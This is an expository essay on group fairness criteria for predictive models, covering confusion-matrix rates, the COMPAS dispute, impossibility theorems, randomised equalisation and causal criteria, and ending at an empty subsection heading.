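# The limits of group fairness criteria and the case for audits by domain experts

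## What the group criteria measure and what an expert audit is

A group fairness criterion tests whether a machine learning model treats groups of people alike by requiring that some statistic of the model's outputs be equal, or nearly equal, across groups such as men and women. Such models are rules that a computer derives from past records. Lenders, courts, hospitals and employers use them to predict, for example, whether an applicant will repay a loan or a defendant will be arrested again.

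Anyone who has a model's predictions, the later outcomes and a record of group membership can compute group fairness statistics, which is a large part of their appeal. Critics hold that the statistics leave out much of what makes a model unfair. Some want domain experts to inspect the model as well, or even instead. A domain expert is someone with professional knowledge of the field where the model is used, such as a loan officer or a nurse, and doesn't need to know any machine learning.

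### One confusion matrix

Most of the criteria come out of one small table, the confusion matrix, which sets a model's predictions against what later happened. The counts below concern COMPAS, a commercial score that estimates the risk that a criminal defendant will reoffend. They come from ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, a 2016 analysis by an American news organisation of scores from Broward County, Florida. COMPAS scores run from 1 to 10. ProPublica treated 5 and above as a flag and took a new arrest within two years as the outcome. These are the 3,696 black defendants:

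| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| New arrest | 1,369 (true positives) | 532 (false negatives) | 1,901 |
| No new arrest | 805 (false positives) | 990 (true negatives) | 1,795 |
| Total | 2,174 | 1,522 | 3,696 |

Five rates follow from it:

- The base rate, or prevalence, is the share of the group that has the outcome: 1,901 of 3,696, or 51%.
- The selection rate is the share that the model flags: 2,174 of 3,696, or 59%.
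- The false positive rate is the share of people without the outcome whom the model flags: 805 of 1,795, or 45%.
- The false negative rate is the share of people with the outcome whom the model misses: 532 of 1,901, or 28%.
- The positive predictive value is the share of flagged people who have the outcome: 1,369 of 2,174, or 63%. One minus this, 37%, is the false discovery rate.

The false positive rate and the false discovery rate both count the same 805 people, who were flagged but did not reoffend. The false positive rate divides that count by everyone who did not reoffend, which gives 45%, while the false discovery rate divides it by everyone who was flagged, which gives 37%. A defendant who will not reoffend has reason to care about the first rate, but the second is more useful to a judge reviewing a flagged defendant's file.

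The word "positive" can mislead because its meaning varies between systems. In COMPAS, a positive is a prediction that the person will reoffend, so a false positive harms that person. A lender may instead use "positive" to mean predicted repayment. A false positive is then a loan to someone who defaults, and a creditworthy applicant who is wrongly refused is a false negative.

### The criteria and the concerns behind them

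A denotes a person's group, Y the outcome (1 if it happens, 0 if not), Ŷ the model's yes-or-no prediction, and S the model's score. P(Ŷ = 1 | A = a) is the share of group a that the model selects.

Demographic parity requires the same selection rate in every group:

P(Ŷ = 1 | A = a) = P(Ŷ = 1 | A = b)

The concern is access to goods such as loans or jobs. If all groups have an equal claim to them, approvals should reach each group in proportion to its size. A looser version allows one group's selection rate to fall to four-fifths of another's, a cutoff that some authors link to the "80 percent rule" in American discrimination law. For scores, the general form is independence, which means the scores have the same distribution in every group.

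Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, made two objections to demographic parity. First, a bank can satisfy it by lending to qualified applicants in one group and unqualified applicants in another, so long as it approves the same percentage of each group. This can happen without malice if the bank has little data on one of the groups. Second, if repayment rates differ between the groups, the criterion rules out even a perfect predictor, because that predictor would approve a larger share of one group than of the other.

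Their alternative was equalized odds, under which false positive and false negative rates are equal across groups:

P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = y, A = a) = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = y, A = b), for y = 0 and for y = 1

Equalized odds concerns how the model's mistakes are distributed across groups. A perfect predictor always satisfies it, but a model that works well only for the majority does not, which gives the model's owner a reason to collect better data on everyone else. Hardt and his co-authors also defined a weaker version, equal opportunity, which requires only that people who would repay (y = 1) have the same chance of getting the loan whatever their group. Separation extends equalized odds to scores by requiring that people with the same outcome have the same distribution of scores whatever their group.

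Calibration within groups is about what a score means. Among people given score s, a fraction s has the outcome, in every group:

P(Y = 1 | S = s, A = a) = s

If a score is calibrated within each group, a loan officer can read a default risk of 0.2 as a one in five chance, whichever group the applicant belongs to. *Classification*, a chapter of a textbook on fairness in machine learning, points out that ordinary training often comes close to this kind of calibration with no special effort, provided the model can detect group membership from its data. A vendor's report that a score is calibrated is therefore weak evidence that anyone worked on fairness.

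Two related conditions are easy to confuse with calibration. Sufficiency requires only that a score mean the same in every group:

P(Y = 1 | S = s, A = a) = P(Y = 1 | S = s, A = b)

A COMPAS score of 7 is not a probability, so COMPAS scores cannot be calibrated in the strict sense. They can still satisfy sufficiency if defendants with the same score are rearrested at the same rate in each group. Replacing each score with that shared rate would make the scores calibrated.

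Predictive parity concerns the flag and ignores the score behind it. It requires equal positive predictive value:

P(Y = 1 | Ŷ = 1, A = a) = P(Y = 1 | Ŷ = 1, A = b)

A calibrated score can fail this once a cutoff is applied. Suppose a lender flags every applicant with a default risk of 0.6 or more, and the only scores in that range are 0.6 and 0.9. One group has 100 people at each score, so 60 + 90 = 150 of its 200 flagged members default, or 75%. Another group has 180 people at 0.6 and 20 at 0.9, so 108 + 18 = 126 of 200 default, or 63%. The default rates among flagged applicants differ even though each score corresponds to the same default rate in both groups. Benger and Ligett (2026) note in *Fair Decisions from Calibrated Scores* that this generally happens even when the scores are the true probabilities.

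Authors do not agree on these names. Benger and Ligett's predictive parity is stricter, since it also requires that unflagged people have the outcome at the same rate in each group. Chouldechova (2017) uses "calibration" for sufficiency in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*. In *Prediction-Based Decisions and Fairness*, Mitchell, Potash and colleagues (2018) complained of "wildly inconsistent terminology", and checking a paper's formula is safer than trusting its label.

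### The COMPAS dispute

The choice among these definitions became a public quarrel in 2016, when ProPublica compared black and white defendants:

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Number | 3,696 | 2,454 |
| Base rate | 51% | 39% |
| Selection rate | 59% | 35% |
| False positive rate | 45% | 23% |
| False negative rate | 28% | 48% |
| Positive predictive value | 63% | 59% |

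ProPublica looked at COMPAS's error rates and concluded that the score was biased against black defendants. Among people with no new arrest, COMPAS had flagged black defendants almost twice as often as white ones. It had also missed white reoffenders far more often than black ones.

Northpointe, the developer of COMPAS, rejected that conclusion in a reply now published as equivant's *Response to ProPublica*. It relied on predictive parity, arguing that a flag was about equally reliable for both groups. Flores, Bechtel and Lowenkamp, in *False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses*, defended the score using a criterion closer to sufficiency. In their analysis of ProPublica's data, 29% of white and 35% of black defendants rated low risk had a new arrest. The figures were 53% and 56% at medium risk, and 73% and 75% at high risk. Black defendants were slightly more likely to have a new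 arrest than white defendants at the same risk level, which is evidence against the charge of bias.

Both sides calculated correctly. COMPAS wrongly flagged 805 black defendants. They made up 45% of the black defendants without a new arrest and 37% of the black defendants it flagged. The corresponding figures for white defendants were 23% and 41%. Chouldechova found that a substantial imbalance in error rates remained when she raised ProPublica's cutoff to 7. She also proved that, when base rates differ between groups, an imperfect score with equal predictive values must have unequal error rates. So the two sides disagreed about which statistic fairness requires to be equal, and more data from Broward County could not have settled that.

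### The same conflict in educational testing

*50 Years of Test (Un)fairness* (Hutchinson and Mitchell, 2018) traces how psychologists studied similar questions about school and employment tests after the US Civil Rights Act of 1964 prompted concern that such tests discriminated. In 1966 Anne Cleary called a test biased against a group if a single prediction line, fitted to everyone, consistently predicted lower results than that group's members achieved. Her definition is a forerunner of sufficiency. Robert Thorndike objected in 1971 that a fair use of a test should select people from each group in proportion to the number who would succeed. COMPAS would fail Thorndike's standard because it produced 1.14 flags for each black defendant who had a new arrest and 0.88 for each white defendant who did.

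Richard Darlington restated both ideas as correlations that same year and showed that they conflict unless the test predicts perfectly or the outcome is unrelated to group. By 1976, Nancy Cole had also formulated equal opportunity, Robert Linn had formulated equal positive predictive value, and Nancy Petersen and Melvin Novick had formulated equalized odds.

Work on definitions then largely stopped. Linn had observed in 1976 that "values are implicit in the models", and another formula could not settle which values to adopt. Practice continued without an agreed definition of fairness. From 1981 the US employment service ranked applicants within their own ethnic group, which in effect equalises selection rates, and Congress banned the method in 1991. In 2001 Cole wrote that three decades of research had produced no analysis that could show unequivocally whether a test was fair.

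One technique from that period, differential item functioning, did last. It compares people of equal ability and picks out any test question that one group answers correctly more often than another. Ideally, test makers then examine the question to find the cause, which requires someone who understands the subject, and they may drop the question. Hutchinson and Mitchell knew of no counterpart for the input features of a machine learning model.

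### What an expert audit is

All the criteria above are observational, meaning one can compute them from the joint distribution of features, group, prediction and outcome, without information about causes. Hardt and colleagues deliberately used only group, prediction and outcome. People outside a company can often see only the scores, and Hardt and colleagues wrote that judging individual features takes subjective interpretation or causal assumptions, which they wanted to avoid.

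An exploratory audit is an inspection of a model's data, features, cases and errors in which nobody sets the questions or measures beforehand. For example, a loan officer reading through refused applications might notice that the model counts employment gaps against applicants, and recognise many of those gaps as parental leave. She could then ask for the refusal rate among applicants back from leave, a group that no one had thought to list.

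The COMPAS dispute contains an example of this sort of knowledge. Flores and colleagues, who worked in and around criminal justice, pointed out that Northpointe had developed its recidivism scales on people under supervision after their cases had ended, mostly probationers and parolees, while ProPublica had tested them on defendants still awaiting trial. The confusion matrix doesn't show this difference. Flores and colleagues used it to fault ProPublica's study, but it could as easily count against a county that gives those scales to pretrial defendants, so expert knowledge can uncover a problem without settling who is responsible for it.

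A metric-based audit estimates the gaps between chosen groups on chosen statistics. ProPublica's error-rate comparison was one such audit, and it followed the method of a 2006 study of a different risk score. *Efficient Active Auditing of Multi-Group Fairness with Bias Probes* (2026) notes that standard audits of this type summarise bias numerically but give no interpretable picture of how the model discriminates. Choosing the statistics still requires judgement. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) argues that every group metric carries moral assumptions, which an audit adopts along with the metric unless someone states them.

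Auditing a model also differs from overseeing its individual decisions, even when the same person does both. A caseworker who overrides a risk score is deciding about one family, while an auditor examines what the model does across many families and whether it should change. A caseworker could correct every bad score she sees without learning that most of them concern one neighbourhood. Evidence on how well professionals override models is therefore only indirect evidence of how well they would audit them.

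An expert audit is also not a way of consulting affected people, those the model makes decisions about. A loan applicant may know things that no loan officer does, such as why the file is misleading or how a refusal affected them. Professionals also have a stake of their own, because the model may have learned from their past decisions.

Whether expert audits are worth having depends on two questions. The more modest one is whether they can supplement the metrics. To do that, they must find real unfairness that the usual statistics miss, without raising so many false alarms that nobody acts on the findings. An expert who looks at enough cases will see some patterns that are due to chance, so a suspicion needs a confirmatory test, which is a statistical test stated in advance and run on data that played no part in forming the suspicion.

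It is much harder to show that expert audits can replace the metrics, because the experts would also have to find what the metrics already find. ProPublica studied more than 3,000 people without a new arrest and found that 45% of the black defendants and 23% of the white defendants had been wrongly flagged. An expert who read the files of twenty such people from each group would expect to find about nine wrongly flagged black defendants and about five white ones, a difference that chance could easily produce.

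## Proofs that the criteria conflict with one another

When two groups have different base rates and nobody can predict the outcome perfectly, the main group fairness criteria conflict mathematically. The conflict behind the COMPAS dispute is therefore not specific to one county's data.

One invented example illustrates most of the proofs. A court uses a model to predict which defendants will fail to appear at a hearing. Of 1,000 rural defendants, who live far from the courthouse, 50% fail to appear, compared with 30% of 1,000 urban defendants.

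### Chouldechova's identity

Chouldechova proved the conflict for yes-or-no flags with a single equation, which comes straight out of the confusion matrix. In a group of N people with base rate p, pN people have the outcome. The model flags all of them except the false negatives, so the number of true positives is

TP = (1 − FNR) × pN

For each correct flag there are (1 − PPV)/PPV wrong ones on average, where PPV is the positive predictive value. The number of false positives is therefore

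FP = TP × (1 − PPV)/PPV

Dividing by the (1 − p)N people without the outcome gives the false positive rate:

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

The factor p/(1 − p) is the odds of the outcome in the group. If two groups have the same PPV and the same false negative rate, the ratio of their false positive rates must equal the ratio of their odds. Rural defendants have odds of 1 to 1 and urban defendants have odds of 3 to 7, so the rural false positive rate must be 7/3 times the urban rate.

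The table gives the counts when the urban PPV equals the rural one (middle column) and when the urban false positive rate equals the rural one instead (last column).

| | Rural | Urban, equal PPV | Urban, equal FPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fail to appear | 500 | 300 | 300 |
| Flagged, fail to appear | 350 | 210 | 210 |
| Flagged, appear | 150 | 90 | 210 |
| False negative rate | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| PPV | 70% | 70% | 50% |
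| False positive rate | 30% | 12.9% | 30% |

The result also follows from how a flag changes a person's odds, which it multiplies by (1 − FNR)/FPR. With both error rates at 30%, that factor is 7/3 in each group. Because the groups start with different odds, the same factor raises the rural odds from 1:1 to 7:3, a 70% chance, but the urban odds from 3:7 to only 1:1, a 50% chance.

The court could also equalise the PPV and the false positive rate and let the false negative rates differ. Lowering the rural false positive rate to 12.9% at a PPV of 70% would limit the court to flagging about 214 rural defendants, 150 of whom would fail to appear. The model would miss 350 of the 500 rural defendants who fail to appear, or 70%, compared with 30% of the urban ones.

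Chouldechova also worked out how unequal error rates affect people when those who are flagged receive a harsher penalty. Among people without the outcome, the difference between the two groups' average penalties is the extra penalty multiplied by the gap in false positive rates. Suppose the court jails flagged defendants for ten days. With equal PPVs, rural defendants who would have appeared spend an average of 3 days in jail, and their urban counterparts spend 1.3.

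### The theorem for scores

Courts and lenders often use a score, and one might hope that its finer gradations leave more room than a flag does. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, showed that they don't. Their theorem concerns three conditions:

- Calibration within groups.
- Balance for the positive class: people who have the outcome get the same average score in each group.
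- Balance for the negative class: people who do not have the outcome get the same average score in each group.

The balance conditions apply the idea of equal error rates to scores. They are weaker than separation because they compare average scores rather than whole distributions. By the theorem, a score can satisfy all three conditions only if the groups have equal base rates or the data allow perfect prediction.

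The proof starts from the total of all scores in a group. Under calibration, if 100 people have a score of 0.4, then 40 of them have the outcome, and their scores also add up to 40. The same holds at every score, so the scores in a group add up to the number of people with the outcome. Let x be the average score of people without the outcome and y the average score of people with it. Balance makes x and y the same in both groups. Dividing the total by the size of the group gives

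(1 − p)x + py = p

This is the equation of a straight line, and each group has its own:

Rural: x = 1 − y

Urban: x = (3/7)(1 − y)

Both equations hold only at y = 1 and x = 0. Everyone who will fail to appear then has a score of 1 and everyone else has a score of 0, which is perfect prediction. If the base rates are equal, the two lines coincide and many solutions exist. For example, giving every person the base rate as a score satisfies all three conditions but doesn't help the court distinguish one person from another.

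Kleinberg and colleagues assumed that the true probability of the outcome is known for every combination of features, so collecting more records of the same kind would not resolve the conflict between the criteria. The features may include group membership, so using separate rules for each group would not resolve it either. Replacing the model with a panel of experienced judges who wrote down a probability for each defendant would also leave the conflict in place, because the theorem applies to scores from any source.

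Kleinberg and colleagues also proved an approximate version. If a score nearly satisfies all three conditions, then the base rates must be nearly equal or the prediction nearly perfect. The size of these approximations matters a good deal in practice, and later work has tried to quantify it.

### Why each pair conflicts

These two theorems do not involve demographic parity. *Classification* proves that any two of independence, separation and sufficiency conflict, with exceptions that differ from pair to pair.

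Independence and sufficiency can both hold only when base rates are equal. Independence means the groups have the same distribution of scores, and sufficiency means each score has the same outcome rate in both groups. A group's base rate is the average of those outcome rates, weighted by how common each score is, so the two groups must have the same base rate. Suppose the court flags 40% of each group, and in both groups 70% of flagged defendants and 20% of unflagged ones fail to appear. Then 0.4 × 0.7 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 40% of each group fail to appear, which contradicts the 50% and 30% we started with. Even perfect prediction violates independence when base rates differ, so it is not an exception here.

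Independence conflicts with separation for a different reason. A group's selection rate is p(1 − FNR) + (1 − p)FPR. If the error rates are equal, the selection rates of two groups differ by

(difference in base rates) × (1 − FNR − FPR)

With both error rates at 30%, the court flags 50% of rural defendants and 42% of urban ones. The 8-point gap is the difference in base rates (0.2) multiplied by 1 − FNR − FPR (0.4). It disappears only if the base rates are equal or 1 − FNR equals FPR. In the second case, the model flags people with and without the outcome equally often, so a flag gives no information about the outcome.

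Bargh, Choenni and ter Braak (2026), in *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds*, give an example of such a useless model. A hypothetical bank preselects mortgage applicants from 6,000 experienced workers, a third of whom would repay on time, and 2,000 young workers, a tenth of whom would. In each group, it preselects 30% of those who would repay and 30% of those who would not. This satisfies demographic parity and equalized odds exactly, but the selection is no better than random. Bargh and colleagues, who work at the research centre of the Dutch justice ministry, note that many legal frameworks rely on demographic parity because it needs no record of true outcomes. They recommend comparing the groups' base rates before enforcing demographic parity.

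This conflict depends on the outcome having only two values. *Classification* notes that independence and separation can coexist when there are three or more.

Chouldechova's identity explains why separation and sufficiency conflict. For flags, the proof applies only if the model makes some false positives. A very cautious court could flag only defendants who are certain to fail to appear. Every flag would be correct, so the false positive rate would be zero in both groups, and the false negative rates could be equal too. Even then, full sufficiency would fail, because unflagged rural defendants would fail to appear at a higher rate than unflagged defendants in the other group. For scores, the textbook's proof assumes that every score leaves some doubt about the outcome in every group.

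The most accurate score that the data allow always satisfies sufficiency, so it generally violates separation. Unequal error rates may harm people, but an auditor who finds them does not yet have evidence that anyone built the model carelessly.

### Equalising one error rate by randomising

A court that insists on calibration could keep one of the two balance conditions and drop the other. *On Fairness and Calibration* (Pleiss, Raghavan and colleagues, 2017) analyzes this option, defining a score's false positive rate as the average score of people without the outcome and its false negative rate as 1 minus the average score of people with the outcome. In a calibrated score, each group's base rate fixes the ratio between these two rates, so they rise and fall together. The court can therefore raise one group's false positive rate to match another's only by making the score less informative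 for the first group.

Pleiss and colleagues do this by withholding information at random. Suppose rural defendants who appear have an average score of 0.25 and urban ones have 0.15. The court wants both averages at 0.25. It picks two-thirds of urban defendants by lot and replaces their scores with the urban base rate, 0.30. The urban average among those who appear becomes

(1/3) × 0.15 + (2/3) × 0.30 = 0.25

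The score is still calibrated, because 30% of the randomly picked defendants fail to appear. But the average score of urban defendants who will fail to appear drops from 0.65 to 0.42, while the rural figure stays at 0.75. Closing the gap of 0.10 among defendants who will appear has widened the gap among those who will not from 0.10 to 0.33. Predictions for rural defendants do not improve, and most urban defendants, picked at random, lose their individual predictions.

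Pleiss and colleagues proved that no calibrated alternative to this method has lower error rates, as long as nobody can improve the original predictions. Sometimes there is no solution. For example, if the rural average had been 0.35, replacing every urban score would have raised the urban average only to 0.30.

They tried the method on three datasets. In census data on income, it equalised false negative rates between women and men but widened the gap in false positive rates. In data on heart disease, it equalised a weighted sum of the two error rates between middle-aged and older adults, and did little harm because the sums were already close. On the COMPAS data, it could not equalise false positive rates, because doing so would have required predictions for white defendants that were worse than giving everyone the base rate.

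Their advice was usually to choose between calibration and equal error rates, and to collect better data on the group that the model serves worst. But better data can only reduce error so far. Than (2026) proves in *No-Free-Fairness* that if some group's outcomes are inherently hard to predict, a rule with equal average error in that group and the rest of the population cannot have a lower overall error than the best achievable for the hard group. Once the data are as good as possible, the only way to equalize error is to make worse predictions for the people who are easier to predict.

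### Approximate parity

All these results concern exact equality, but few organisations would call a model unfair over a gap of one percentage point. In *The Possibility of Fairness*, Bell, Bynum and colleagues (2022) counted the combinations of false positive rates, false negative rates and PPVs that are arithmetically possible for two groups when small gaps are allowed. They divided each rate into one-point steps and covered base rates from 1% to 99%. They found 3,640 combinations with no tolerance and 199,314 with a tolerance of 10 points. These totals depend on the step size, so only the comparison between them is meaningful. At a tolerance of 5 points, many combinations were possible as long as base rates differed by less than 20 points.

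The room is larger still if one asks for equal accuracy in place of equal PPV. For a tolerance of γ and a base rate gap of g, Bell and colleagues showed that the share of all possible pairs of error rates that can meet the tolerance is

4γ/g − 4γ²/g²

At γ = 0.05 and g = 0.20, this comes to 75%. Accuracy is easier to equalise. A model with false positive and false negative rates of 30% for both rural and urban defendants is 70% accurate for each group, but its flags are right 70% of the time for one group and 50% for the other.

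A tolerance in percentage points can make a model that flags few people look fairer than it is. Suppose the court's model has a PPV of 70% in both groups but flags only 20% of the people who will fail to appear. The false positive rates are then 8.6% for rural defendants and 3.7% for urban ones. The gap is just under 5 points and would pass, yet a rural defendant who would have appeared is still 7/3 times as likely to be flagged as an urban one. Bell and colleagues recognized this problem and in their experiments required the ratio of each rate between groups to lie between 0.8 and 1.2.

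The experiments used five real datasets: Ukrainian school examinations, Portuguese pupils' grades, Taiwanese credit, diabetes in Bangladesh, and American census records. These provided 32 pairs, each combining an outcome, such as failing mathematics, with a sensitive attribute, such as sex. For each pair, a program searched for k people whose selection would meet all three ratio limits without lowering the PPV, which the researchers had capped at 70%.

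Bell and colleagues found a solution for at least some k, the share of people selected, in 29 of the 32 pairs. In 15 of them, every k worked. In the other 14, solutions existed when the program selected 5% of people but not once the share reached a higher level, which ranged from 10% to 90%. So a limit on places, such as a small number of tutoring slots, can make the criteria easier to meet. Bell and colleagues explain that when a calibrated model selects fewer people, its selections can be limited to the surest cases. This raises the PPV, and as the PPV rises the groups' false positive rates converge towards zero.

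The size of the gap between base rates was a poor predictor of whether the program would find a solution. The program found none for a Ukrainian language examination, where the base rates for girls and boys were 4% and 11%, but it found solutions for long journeys to work in the census data, where the base rates of racial groups ranged from 49% to 69%. This is roughly what one would expect from Chouldechova's identity, which depends on the ratio of the odds rather than the difference in percentage points.

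The program knew every person's outcome when it made its selections, so I would not read 29 out of 32 as a success rate for models. Bell and colleagues showed that acceptable selections exist but left open how to train a model that finds them.

When places are scarce, a selection can also meet the ratio limits despite a large disparity between groups. Suppose the court uses its predictions to hand out 120 free rides to the courthouse. It gives 50 to rural defendants, 35 of whom would otherwise fail to appear, and 70 to urban defendants, 49 of whom would. The PPV is 70% and the false positive rate is 3% in both groups. The false negative rates are 93% and 84%, a ratio of 0.9, so all three limits are met. Yet the rides reach 7% of the rural defendants who need one and 16% of the urban defendants who do. The same selection would fail badly if the limit applied to the share of people reached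 instead of the false negative rate. Bell and colleagues advise settling the tolerance in advance with stakeholders and subject experts, and the example suggests that the choice of rate needs the same discussion.

### Calibrated scores and equal-error decisions

Another way to avoid the conflict is to keep exact equality but apply the criteria to different things. *Classification* notes that its proof does not cover a calibrated score paired with a separate yes-or-no decision based on that score. Reich and Vijaykumar (2020), in *A Possibility in Algorithmic Fairness*, used this exception by calibrating the score and equalising the error rates of the decision.

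In the court example, start with flags that have error rates of 30% in both groups. Give each defendant a score equal to the outcome rate among people in the same group with the same flag:

| | Rural | Urban |
|---|---|---|
| Score if flagged | 0.70 | 0.50 |
| Score if not flagged | 0.30 | 0.16 |

These scores are calibrated within each group, apart from rounding. A judge who detains everyone with a score of 0.4 or more, regardless of where they live, detains exactly the flagged defendants, so the error rates are equal.

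Kleinberg's theorem still holds here. Among defendants who would appear, the average score is 0.42 for rural people and 0.26 for urban people, so the scores are not balanced even though the decisions have equal error rates. The PPVs also remain unequal, at 70% and 50%, as Chouldechova's identity requires.

Reich and Vijaykumar proved that such a score exists exactly when, in each group, the PPV of the decision is at least the cutoff and the share of unflagged people who have the outcome is below it. In the example, any cutoff above 0.30 and up to 0.50 works. If the judge moves the cutoff to 0.6, no urban defendants are detained, but 30% of rural defendants who would have appeared are still detained. The designer therefore has to know the cutoff beforehand, and the judge has to stick to it.

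The method also needs features that predict well enough in both groups, and it generally changes some of the decisions that the most accurate score would produce. Reich and Vijaykumar report that it removed the error gaps on the COMPAS data while keeping the score calibrated. Pleiss and colleagues had found no solution on that data because they equalised averages of the score itself. In a lending example with applicants of different educational backgrounds, the method earned the lender more profit and gave creditworthy applicants a better chance of a loan than leaving out the sensitive features did.

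### When people respond to the rule

The theorems also take base rates as fixed, an assumption that Penn and Patty (2026) drop in *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior*. In their model, people choose whether to comply with a requirement, and the choice depends on what they stand to gain or lose from the resulting decision. If an institution can change those stakes, it can change the base rates, and equal base rates are one of the exceptions in Kleinberg's theorem.

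In their design, the institution first randomises some decisions so that the error rates are equal across groups. It then sets the stakes separately for each group until both comply at the same rate. The two groups end up with identical confusion matrices, so equalized odds and predictive parity both hold.

The drawback is that the same decision has different consequences for different people. Suppose the court fines defendants whom it judges, from incomplete records, to have skipped a hearing without good reason. Rural defendants have a longer journey, so it may take a larger fine to make them attend as often as urban ones. The statistics would then match because the court had punished rural defendants more heavily for the same finding. Penn and Patty do not recommend this. They note that institutions already attach different consequences to the same decision, as with means-tested benefits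 and fines scaled to income, and they show that equal stakes are compatible with the statistical criteria in a broad set of circumstances.

The result depends on people knowing the rule and being able to change their behaviour in response. It also treats as fixed how hard it is for each group to comply and how good the evidence about each group is. A court that paid for rural defendants' transport would make compliance easier, but the design does not cover such changes. The method is of no use where people do not choose the outcome, as with most medical diagnoses.

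## Proofs that meeting the criteria does not show a model is fair

When base rates are equal across groups, a model can meet all the main group criteria at once. Even then, meeting them would not show that the model is fair, because fair and unfair models can produce the same statistics.

### Identical records with different causes

*Fairness Under Feature Exemptions* (Dutta, Venkatesh and colleagues, 2020) gives a pair of simple examples. In the first, a company decides who sees an advert for a programming job. It knows each person's sex and whether they scored high or low on a coding test, and all four combinations are equally common. The company shows the advert only to men with high scores and women with low scores. Half of the men and half of the women see it, so the rule satisfies demographic parity exactly.

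If the test measures skill in the same way for everyone, the rule hides the advert from every skilled woman. But suppose the women took an older version of the test, on which the score is the number of mistakes. A low score then means that a woman is skilled, and the rule shows the advert to the skilled people of both sexes and nobody else. The records of sex, score and decision are the same in both cases, so every statistic computed from them is also the same.

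Dutta and colleagues used such a pair to prove that no observational measure can meet two requirements that seem reasonable: it should be zero when a person's sex makes no difference to the decision, and above zero when a rule hides the advert from skilled women. The measures they examined fail in opposite directions. Comparing men and women with the same test score gives the largest possible gap in both cases, which is a false alarm if the women's scores count mistakes. Unique information, which measures what can be learned about sex from the decision beyond what can be learned from the test score, is zero in both cases, so it misses the unfair one.

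These records do not include the outcome, however. If the company later learned who could program well, it could tell the two cases apart by their error rates. Hardt and colleagues had already constructed a harder pair of cases in which the outcome is known.

Their example has two equally large groups of loan applicants. In group 1, 88% repay, and in group 2, 12% do. There are two versions of how this comes about:

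- In the home-language version, the lender knows what language applicants speak at home, which identifies their group, and has a financial record that is evidence of whether they will repay. The most accurate score is the financial record plus 1 for group 1 and minus 1 for group 2.
- In the income version, repayment depends only on income, and the most accurate score is income itself.

The data match because group, score and outcome have the same joint distribution in both versions. In the home-language version, the odds of repayment before anyone looks at the financial record are e^(2a), where a is 1 for group 1 and −1 for group 2. A financial record of x multiplies these odds by e^(2x), so they become e^(2(a + x)), or e^(2s) for an applicant with score s. In the income version, Hardt and colleagues set the odds to e^(2s) and gave each group a distribution of incomes that matches its distribution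 of scores in the home-language version.

Here are two applicants with the same score:

| | Applicant from group 1 | Applicant from group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Most accurate score | 0 | 0 |
| Chance of repaying | 50% | 50% |
| Financial record (home-language version) | −1 | +1 |
| Income (income version) | 0 | 0 |
| Score adjusted to meet equalized odds | −1 | +1 |

In the home-language version, the applicant from group 2 has the better financial record, but the lender marks them down for the language they speak at home. In the income version, the two applicants have the same income and the lender treats them alike. In both versions, the score satisfies sufficiency and violates equalized odds, so neither criterion distinguishes what looks like profiling from what looks like ordinary lending.

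The last row matters more for anyone hoping to certify a model. Its adjusted score satisfies equalized odds in both versions. In the home-language version, the score is just the financial record, which seems a fair basis for a loan. In the income version, two people with equal incomes get scores two points apart because they belong to different groups. Some people would defend that difference as a correction for past disadvantage, but they would need to know it is happening.

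Giving the auditor every feature would not help by itself. Income in one version equals the group adjustment plus the financial record in the other, so a table could contain all three columns and still fit both causal accounts. Hardt and colleagues concluded that neither satisfying nor violating their criterion proves whether a model is fair. They thought it useful for finding concerns, but wrote that resolving them was "ultimately impossible without substantial domain-specific investigation".

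### What causal criteria add

A causal criterion can distinguish these cases because it concerns what would have happened to a person under different circumstances. One such criterion is counterfactual fairness, which Kusner and colleagues proposed in 2017. Kilbertus (2021), in *Beyond traditional assumptions in fair machine learning*, explains it as follows. Take a person from group a with features x. Their chance of being selected must be the same as it would have been if they had belonged to group b:

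P(Ŷ(a) = 1 | X = x, A = a) = P(Ŷ(b) = 1 | X = x, A = a)

Here Ŷ(b) is the prediction the person would have received if their group had been changed, including any effects of that change on their other features. If the coding test measures skill in the same way for everyone, a skilled woman does not see the advert but would have seen it as a man, so the rule fails. If women's scores count mistakes, a skilled woman sees the advert now and would also have seen it as a man, because she would have taken the newer test and scored high, so the rule passes.

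To apply the criterion, an analyst needs a causal graph, a diagram with an arrow from each cause to its effects. Data alone rarely determine the arrows because one probability distribution usually fits several graphs, as Baer, Gilbert and Wells (2019) point out in *Fairness criteria through the lens of directed acyclic graphical models*. Kilbertus illustrates the problem with graduate admissions at Berkeley, where women had a lower acceptance rate than men overall but the gap reversed within departments. The same joint distribution of sex, other features and decisions could arise whether sex affects the decision directly or affects only which department people apply to.

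Analysts usually add assumptions that they cannot fully test. One is that no unrecorded factor affects both a feature and the outcome. Another is faithfulness, which rules out causal effects that cancel exactly and leave no statistical trace. Baer and colleagues consider such cancellation unusual unless someone has constructed the variables carefully, as a designer does when removing the influence of sex from a score. In both versions of the job advert, sex affects the decision, yet half of each sex sees the advert, so an analyst who assumed faithfulness would have to rule out both versions.

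Nobody can observe the same person in both groups, and it can be unclear what the comparison means. Kilbertus asks whether imagining a pregnant applicant as a man means imagining someone who was born male or someone the recruiter merely perceives as male, and whether that man would be pregnant. The effect of a name on a recruiter is easier to test. When researchers randomised the names on job applications, names typical of white Americans drew considerably more interview invitations than names typical of African Americans. But this experiment doesn't measure any disadvantage that the applicant met earlier. Kilbertus also developed ways to calculate how unfair a model could become if an unrecorded factor of limited strength were at work, which at least shows how the result depends on assuming that no such factor exists.

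Even a complete causal graph would not settle which effects are acceptable. Dutta and colleagues let an employer excuse a disparity that comes from a "critical" feature, such as a coding test for a programming job or weightlifting ability for a firefighter. The idea comes from American employment law, which allows some disparities if the business needs the requirement that causes them. In *Griggs v. Duke Power*, the US Supreme Court rejected an employer's aptitude tests because they were not related to the job. Equalized odds cannot replace the judgement of whether a requirement is related to the job. If past hiring scores gave weight to a biased aptitude test, a model that reproduces those scores perfectly satisfies equalized odds, because it makes no errors against the historical record, but it also repeats the bias.

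### Unfairness to subgroups

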